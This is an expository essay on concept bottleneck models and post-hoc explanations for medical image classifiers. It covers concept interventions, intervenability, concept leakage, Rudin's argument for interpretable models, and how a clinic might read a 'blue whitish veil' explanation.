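### Correcting a concept in the original network

A person who intervenes on a concept answers "yes" or "no", but the classifier takes a score on its own scale. In their bird experiments, Koh and colleagues therefore replaced a "yes" with the 95th percentile of the scores seen in training and a "no" with the 5th percentile. A PCBM's scores also have no natural values for "yes" and "no", so intervening on it requires a similar rule.

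Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, found a way to intervene on the original network without replacing its head. It answers Koh and colleagues' objection that nobody knows how to change a network's internal numbers to match a corrected concept. The method has three steps:

1. Train a probe q to predict the concepts from the embedding h, using a small set of images with concept labels.
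2. When a user supplies corrected concept values c′, look for an embedding h′ that is close to h and on which the probe gives those values.
3. Pass h′ through the rest of the original network to get a new prediction.

The second step chooses the h′ that minimises

λ · L(q(h′), c′) + d(h, h′),

where L measures how far the probe's output is from the corrected values and d is the distance between the two embeddings. A large λ insists on the correction, and a small one keeps the embedding close to where it was.

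If a user says that the zebra at (1, 2, 2) has no mane, the method makes the same change as the deletion test did. The original head's score stays at 5, while the same correction lowers the PCBM's score to 1.

The method still depends on the concept vectors. With the bad "mane" vector, (0, 1, 1), removing the mane would move the embedding to (1, 0, 0). The original head's score would drop from 5 to 1, and the user would conclude that manes affect the score when the grass caused the drop.

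### Intervenability

Laguna and colleagues call a model intervenable if correcting its concepts improves its predictions, and they define intervenability as

average of [loss before the correction − loss after the correction].

Suppose a network's probability for the right diagnosis rises from 0.4 to 0.8 after a doctor corrects a concept. The cross-entropy loss falls from 0.92 to 0.22, so this patient contributes about 0.69 to the average. A negative average means the corrections increased the loss overall.

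An average improvement near zero doesn't prove that the network ignores the concepts. A network that was already right about everything would also have almost nothing to gain, and a poor probe could move the embedding in the wrong direction. In an experiment on animal photographs, nonlinear probes produced larger improvements than linear ones on the same network. A test of whether a network uses a concept should also measure how much its output changes, whether or not it improves.

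The definition can also serve as a training objective. Fine-tuning for intervenability minimises

(1 − β) · (ordinary loss) + β · (loss after the correction).

In their experiments, Laguna and colleagues set β to 1 and trained only the layers after the embedding, so the backbone and the probe stayed fixed. This training teaches the head to use corrected concepts. In the zebra example, it could give weight to the mane entry, which the original head ignored. The fine-tuned network has a different decision boundary, so its response to a correction is evidence only about the new head. A hospital would get a model that its doctors can correct, but it would learn nothing more about the diagnoses the old model had already made.

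### Corrections on chest x-rays

Laguna and colleagues applied all this to MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of chest x-rays. The task was to predict whether the radiologist's report recorded any finding, and the concepts were 13 other labels from the reports, such as edema and fracture. These labels nearly determine the answer, so a model that used them properly should predict more accurately when given their true values.

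| Model | Concepts, AUROC | Finding or not, AUROC | Effect of correcting concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.743 | 0.789 | No improvement |
| Ordinary concept bottleneck | 0.744 | 0.765 | Improvement |
| Post-hoc CBM | 0.707 | 0.801 | Slight improvement, none, or harm |
| Network fine-tuned for intervenability | 0.744 | 0.808 | Largest improvement |

Correcting concepts did not usefully change the original network's predictions. Laguna and colleagues suggest that the network may not rely much on these concepts. If so, listing them beside its output would have been a poor explanation, even though a probe could detect them moderately well. After fine-tuning, corrections helped more than in the ordinary concept bottleneck, and the predictions were also better before any corrections. Results were similar on CheXpert, a second x-ray collection.

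The post-hoc CBM is the most difficult case for the method so far. It predicted findings better than the original network (0.801 against 0.789), and its output depended entirely on its concept values. Yet replacing those values with the true ones barely improved its predictions and sometimes made them worse. Adding a residual path did not change this. The model was adapted from the published methods, with some design choices changed for a fair comparison, so a PCBM with a sparse linear classifier might behave somewhat differently.

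Laguna and colleagues think leakage may be responsible. Suppose a classifier tells cats from dogs by their "head" scores, which are 0.9 for cats and 0.8 for dogs. If a user sees that a dog certainly has a head and raises its score to 1, the concept value becomes more accurate, but the classifier answers "cat". Koh and colleagues had seen the same kind of failure in a model they trained jointly with very little weight on concept accuracy. Supplying the true concepts made its x-ray grades slightly less accurate.

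The results on other data fit this account. In simulated data where the concepts completely determined the class, corrections to the post-hoc CBM worked nearly as well as corrections to the fine-tuned network. When Laguna and colleagues left some of the relevant information out of the concepts, so that the concept scores had to encode information beyond their own concepts, corrections made the post-hoc CBM worse. On the animal photographs, where 85 attributes describe each species, corrections worked on every type of model. A post-hoc CBM seems safest to correct when its concept list is complete, which it seldom is in medicine.

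Fine-tuning needs images with concept labels, though not many. On the simulated data, it still worked with 0.5% of the original labelled set, while corrections helped the post-hoc CBM much less as the set shrank. Laguna and colleagues got useful results on CIFAR-10 with concept labels from CLIP, but mistakes in such labels would carry over to the probe.

### Letting one correction update the others

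In all these models, correcting concepts by hand can be slow. A doctor who tells a concept bottleneck model that a lesion has blue whitish veils changes only that one value, even if veils usually come with irregular streaks. Post-hoc stochastic concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2025, add a small module that predicts how the concepts vary together. "Post-hoc" has a different meaning here, which is that the module is added to an existing concept bottleneck model without retraining the whole model.

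The module treats the concept values as draws from a multivariate normal distribution, the bell curve for several quantities at once. When a user changes concept i, the expected value of concept j changes by

(covariance of i and j / variance of i) × (change in i).

Marcou and colleagues use the same rule to update a residual. If the ratio is one half for veils and streaks, raising the veils value by 2 increases the skin model's malignant score by 0.918 for veils and a further 0.131 for streaks. The added module improved predictions and made interventions more efficient, because each correction supplied information about several concepts.

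The benefit depends on whether the correlations hold for the patient or photograph in question. If "mane" and "dry grass" were both concepts and always appeared together in training, marking "mane" as present for a horse in a stable would also raise the value for "dry grass". The user would have to notice this and correct the value for "dry grass" too.

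## Why a separately fitted explanation may not be enough: the argument and its objections

Correcting a concept and watching the prediction is a good test of an explanation, but few readers of explanations will run it. A doctor sees a diagnosis with a list of concepts beside it and has to decide how far to rely on the diagnosis. The case for caution has four steps:

1. Anyone who uses an explanation to trust, contest or correct a decision needs it to track what the decision depends on.
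2. Fitting a concept account separately from the decision does nothing to make it track the decision.
3. High accuracy and plausible concepts don't show that it tracks the decision anyway.
4. So such an account can't by itself justify relying on the decision.

An explanation tracks a decision, in this sense, if it would have been different had the decision depended on something else. It does not have to reproduce every calculation in the network. Even if the argument is sound, a separately fitted explanation may happen to be right, and the doctor may have other good reasons to rely on the network, such as a long record of correct diagnoses.

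### What people use explanations for

*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) supports the opening premise, although it argues for the other side of the debate. In its example, a manager rejects a plan to improve an organisation's computer systems and cites the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect the manager's own job. Lack of money may be a good reason to say no, but an employee who finds the money will get the same answer, because the decision never depended on it. Hatherley and colleagues concede that such a justification can't reliably guide action. Similarly, if the hospital's screen cites a blue whitish veil but the network never used veils, a patient who proves there is no veil will get the same result.

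Oh (2024), in *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability*, objects that explanations can still help people understand the phenomenon being modelled, even if they only approximate the model. Oh's example is a study by Klein and colleagues, who used explanation methods on networks that detect type 2 diabetes in stained sections of the pancreas. The best network relied less on the insulin-producing beta cells than on other hormone cells and nerve tissue, and the explanations also highlighted nearby fat cells. Klein and colleagues then measured the distance from the clusters of hormone cells to fat cells, and found that it was significantly shorter in patients with diabetes, after allowing for age, sex and body mass index.

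The objection succeeds for this use. The measurements support the finding about fat cells even if the explanation misdescribed the network. A PCBM suits such work because its weights are learned from true diagnoses, so they indicate which visible signs go with melanoma. Its concept vectors can also help show what an embedding contains. But neither use requires anyone to rely on a particular diagnosis, so the premise still holds for trusting, contesting and correcting diagnoses.

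Hatherley and colleagues also point out that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match how the experts reached their judgements. This would defeat a premise that required an explanation to replicate the reasoning, but it is a much weaker objection to one that requires only tracking. A dermatologist who cites a veil will usually reconsider the diagnosis when a colleague shows that it was a reflection from the lamp, whatever first prompted the diagnosis. When a PCBM is used to explain the original network, making the same correction to the PCBM's explanation may not change the network's prediction at all.

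### Two classifiers on one backbone

The second premise holds because a PCBM's training never uses the original head. But the argument fails when a strict PCBM, one with no residual path, makes the prediction itself, because its weights then track the decision by construction and no explanation is fitted separately. PCBM-h falls in between, since its concept weights contribute to the decision but were fixed before the residual was fitted.

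For a hospital that keeps its old head, the best reply is that the old head and the PCBM share a backbone, so any information the old head uses must be in the embedding the PCBM also uses. This makes some overlap likely, especially if the backbone and the old head were trained together. But the two classifiers can still weigh that information differently. The two zebra classifiers shared a backbone and agreed on every training image, yet one relied on manes and the other on grass.

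In an extreme case, the shared backbone would guarantee agreement. Suppose training had reduced all the differences between lesions to a single direction d, so that every embedding had the form h₀ + t·d. Any accurate linear classifier would then have to use t, so the two heads would base their decisions on the same quantity. But every concept score would also be a constant plus a multiple of t. "Blue whitish veil" and "irregular streaks" would be the same measurement on different scales, and choosing one over the other would add no information about the lesion. Real embeddings vary in more directions, which lets concept scores carry different information but also lets the two heads base their decisions on different quantities. The shared backbone is therefore a reason to expect similar predictions from the two heads, but a poor reason to expect them to rely on the same concepts.

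### Accuracy, medical sense and measured fidelity

The best support for the third premise is a case study of COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use in parole and bail decisions to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to explain the scores, found that the model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that this doesn't follow. Most such scores use age and criminal history, which both correlate with race in the data, so an explanatory model could use race and reproduce a score's predictions well even if the score itself never uses race. Rudin argues that ProPublica's model couldn't settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but doesn't claim to know that it ignores race.

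Plausibility is no more reliable a guide than accuracy. Hatherley and colleagues cite work by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained networks.

Still, the skin model's agreement with expert knowledge is moderate evidence that its concept vectors measure something medically relevant. Its published lists put three concepts under "malignant" and three under "benign", all where a dermatologist would expect them. Randomly dividing the six names into two lists of three would produce this arrangement one time in 20. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because opposites such as regular and irregular streaks are bound to go on opposite lists.

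A medically sensible list is almost no evidence about the old head. The old head might use veils, or it might use rulers that doctors tended to place beside suspicious lesions. With the same backbone, training the PCBM would produce exactly the same list in both cases, because veils go with melanoma in the true labels either way. The objection therefore succeeds for a strict PCBM, where a sensible list supports the classifier in use, but fails for the old network with a PCBM beside it.

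Researchers can also measure fidelity by counting disagreements, comparing probabilities as Kumar and Ahuja do, or comparing weights when both heads are linear. This lets them avoid the conclusion without refuting the premise, which concerns only accuracy and plausibility. A hospital that has compared the two heads is no longer relying on the account "by itself". But the zebra PCBM and a race-based copy of COMPAS would both have passed a comparison of outputs on ordinary test data, so the hospital needs the heads' weights, or images in which the suspected features don't always occur together.

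### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin concludes from such cases that people making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use models they can read directly. She argues that if an explanation reproduced everything the original model computes, nobody would need the original, so an explanation worth having alongside it must be wrong somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and Rudin concludes that a user can then trust neither the explanation nor the model. Users also have two models to troubleshoot instead of one. Lecture slides from the University of Cambridge's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) course contain a similar criticism, that post-hoc methods may double the sources of error.

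The other part of the argument is that black boxes are often unnecessary. Rudin compares COMPAS, which needs more than 130 factors, with three if-then rules that use only age, sex and the number of past offences, and finds similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin suggests banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker rule would require organisations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

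The dilemma is weaker than it seems. We can rewrite a linear head exactly as a sum of named concepts and an unnamed remainder, which is both readable and correct. Rudin would reply that such a head was interpretable all along, but then "explanations must be wrong" is true almost by definition. The COMPAS argument is much stronger, because it applies even when the explanation's predictions match the model's perfectly.

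The claim about accuracy is also easier to defend for courts than for skin clinics, because Rudin finds little difference between simple and complex models mainly on structured data with meaningful features, such as age and past arrests. In a skin photograph, a model first has to detect features such as a blue whitish veil. A PCBM's sparse linear layer is the kind of model Rudin recommends, but its inputs come from a frozen network that nobody can interpret. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also found that the skin PCBM performed slightly worse than the original network, so a ban on black boxes that applied only when an interpretable model performed equally well would still allow the original. The weaker rule seems more useful here, since it would show a clinic how much performance it would lose by using the interpretable classifier.

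### The defence of approximate explanations

Hatherley and colleagues reply that approximate explanations can help people even if they don't reproduce a network's reasoning. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with an AI system were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at identifying lung lesions when they also saw heatmaps of the regions that influenced the system's output. With the heatmaps, they were also more likely to follow the system when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Wang and Yin found that explanations improved people's ability to predict how a model's output would change with its input.

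Hatherley and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Jesus and colleagues found that explanations sometimes made teams of people and AI perform worse. Eiband and colleagues found that explanations with no real content produced about as much trust as genuine ones, so a doctor's trust in an explanation is poor evidence of its quality. Hatherley and colleagues suggest asking doctors for their own judgement before showing them the system's. That should reduce overconfidence, but the explanation could still be wrong.

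I would not extend these benefits to every arrangement.

Hatherley and colleagues define post-hoc explanations as approximations of a black box based on its past inputs and outputs, but methods such as heatmaps use the network's own calculations. A defence of approximations applies to a PCBM trained to imitate the old head, but not to one trained on true diagnoses, because that PCBM doesn't approximate the old head.

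Oh replies to Rudin that an interpretable model simplifies the world just as a post-hoc explanation simplifies a model, so anyone who accepts one imperfect fit should be willing to accept the other. But the second kind of error is harder to detect. An interpretable skin model that fits the world badly makes wrong diagnoses, which biopsies will expose. When an explanation fits a network badly, the network's diagnoses can still be right, so the clinic's records will not reveal that the stated reasons were wrong. Oh requires users to test explanations and state their limits, but concedes that the proposal has no measurable criteria yet.

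### Training the concepts in from the start

If separate fitting causes the problem, the natural remedy is to train the model on the concepts from the start, as Koh and colleagues did, so that its decision has to pass through the concept values. A strict PCBM already has that property, so the remedy is an improvement only if it produces concept values that measure the concepts they are named after.

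In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and Bhatt (2021) doubt that these models do. They used post-hoc methods to examine which parts of the input contributed to each predicted concept, and found nothing that corresponded meaningfully to the concepts. Readers who distrust post-hoc methods therefore have reason to be somewhat cautious about the result.

Another experiment avoids that difficulty. *Learn to explain yourself, when you can* (Lockhart, Magazzeni and Veloso, 2022) describes a test by Mahinpei and colleagues in which a concept bottleneck model had to tell odd digits from even ones. Its only concepts were "is a three" and "is a four", and the training images contained no threes or fours. The true value of both concepts was therefore always "no", which doesn't help with the task. The model still did substantially better than chance, so its graded concept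 values must have carried other information about the digits.

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace this to the training objective, which rewards a concept value for containing everything needed to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the worst case, a single value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective.

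Their remedy, the Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model, penalizes concept values that differ from a target that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the targets are 3 and −3. A "head" value that ran slightly higher for cats than for dogs would be penalized. The table gives class accuracy in percent, and the last column shows results with the penalty at its strongest setting.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | Concept bottleneck | Minimal bottleneck |
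|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 100.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 77.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 91.6 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

On Shapes3D, the task was to predict an object's shape from concepts that contained very little information about it. The ordinary concept bottleneck predicted every concept and shape correctly, so it would have looked flawless to a user, but about 70 points of its accuracy came from information outside those concepts. Almudévar and colleagues chose the concepts to expose this, and the losses on real photographs were only two to four points. The concept values on Shapes3D also contained some information about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task.

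Lockhart and colleagues use a simpler remedy. They train the classifier on the true concept labels and pass it only a yes or no for each concept, so it can't use small differences in the scores. Neither this nor the minimal bottleneck ensures that a "yes" comes from the right evidence, so a model could still output "yes" for "grey leg" based on the bird's body.

Joint training can make leakage worse because the class labels can reshape the concept values. A PCBM avoids this, but its concept scores can still pick up the considerable class information already in the embedding. Building concepts into the model closes the gap between explanation and decision, as a strict PCBM does, but does not establish that the scores measure the concepts they are named after.

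### "Blue whitish veil" on a clinic's screen

Suppose a clinic's screen shows "malignant" and lists "blue whitish veil" as the top concept. As in the earlier example, the veil adds 0.918 to the PCBM's malignant score. For simplicity, assume that the veil has no weight for "benign" and that lesions without a veil usually score 0.

If the clinic has deployed a strict PCBM and "malignant" leads by 0.6, the doctor can infer that the veil score decided the diagnosis, because "benign" would lead by 0.318 without it. The doctor still has to look at the lesion to find out whether it has a veil, since the score doesn't establish that.

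If there is a veil, the model's prediction partly reflects evidence the doctor already had, so the doctor shouldn't count that evidence twice. The doctor can also add information the model lacks, such as the patient's report that the mole has grown in the past month. Rudin makes the same point about judges. COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and a transparent score would let a judge see the omission and allow for it.

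If there is no veil, the diagnosis has lost its main support. Accepting "benign" instead would still be rash, because the veil score may have reflected other signs of melanoma, and correcting concepts in a post-hoc CBM for chest x-rays barely helped. The doctor should examine the lesion without relying on the model.

People do catch some errors this way. In the email study by Bogani and colleagues, when the model chose the wrong class, participants who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only its label. In the bird study, the researchers picked photographs in which every concept was clearly visible, but participants changed only 33% of the wrongly detected concepts, along with 5% of the correct ones. The participants were laypeople with six concepts to check, and the concepts were always part of the model that made the prediction.

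With PCBM-h, the screen can show the same 0.918 and mean much less. The lead of 0.6 might consist of −0.3 from the concepts and +0.9 from the residual, in which case the veil heads the list of reasons for a diagnosis that the concepts as a whole opposed. The clinic should at least display the two parts separately. Even when the concepts supply most of the lead, the residual may offset the veil. Since both parts are linear, an engineer can check this by calculating

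v · (w_c + w_r),

where v is the veil vector, and w_c and w_r are the malignant-minus-benign weights of the concept part and the residual in embedding space. A result near zero means that moving the embedding towards "veil" hardly affects the diagnosis. Without this figure, the doctor knows only that the veil score added 0.918 to one part of a sum. A doctor who sees no veil can't simply subtract that amount, because the residual would stay as it was. In return for this uncertainty, PCBM-h ranks about 1.5 more of every 100 malignant–benign pairs correctly than the strict PCBM.

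If the clinic keeps its old network and shows the PCBM's concepts beside the network's diagnosis, the doctor may take "blue whitish veil" as a suggestion to look for one. Finding a veil is evidence of melanoma, but it doesn't confirm the network's reasoning. If there is no veil, the concept score was wrong, but that doesn't undermine the network's diagnosis. The dangerous mistake is to dismiss a correct "malignant" diagnosis because its supposed reason is false. A heading such as "signs to check" rather than "reasons for this diagnosis" would make that mistake less likely.

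The clinic could do better by using the old head's weights, as Kim and colleagues do, to calculate how moving along the veil direction affects the diagnosis the doctor receives. If the result is clearly positive, and someone has also checked that the direction responds to veils, the clinic could justifiably tell the doctor that the veil direction counts towards malignancy in this network.
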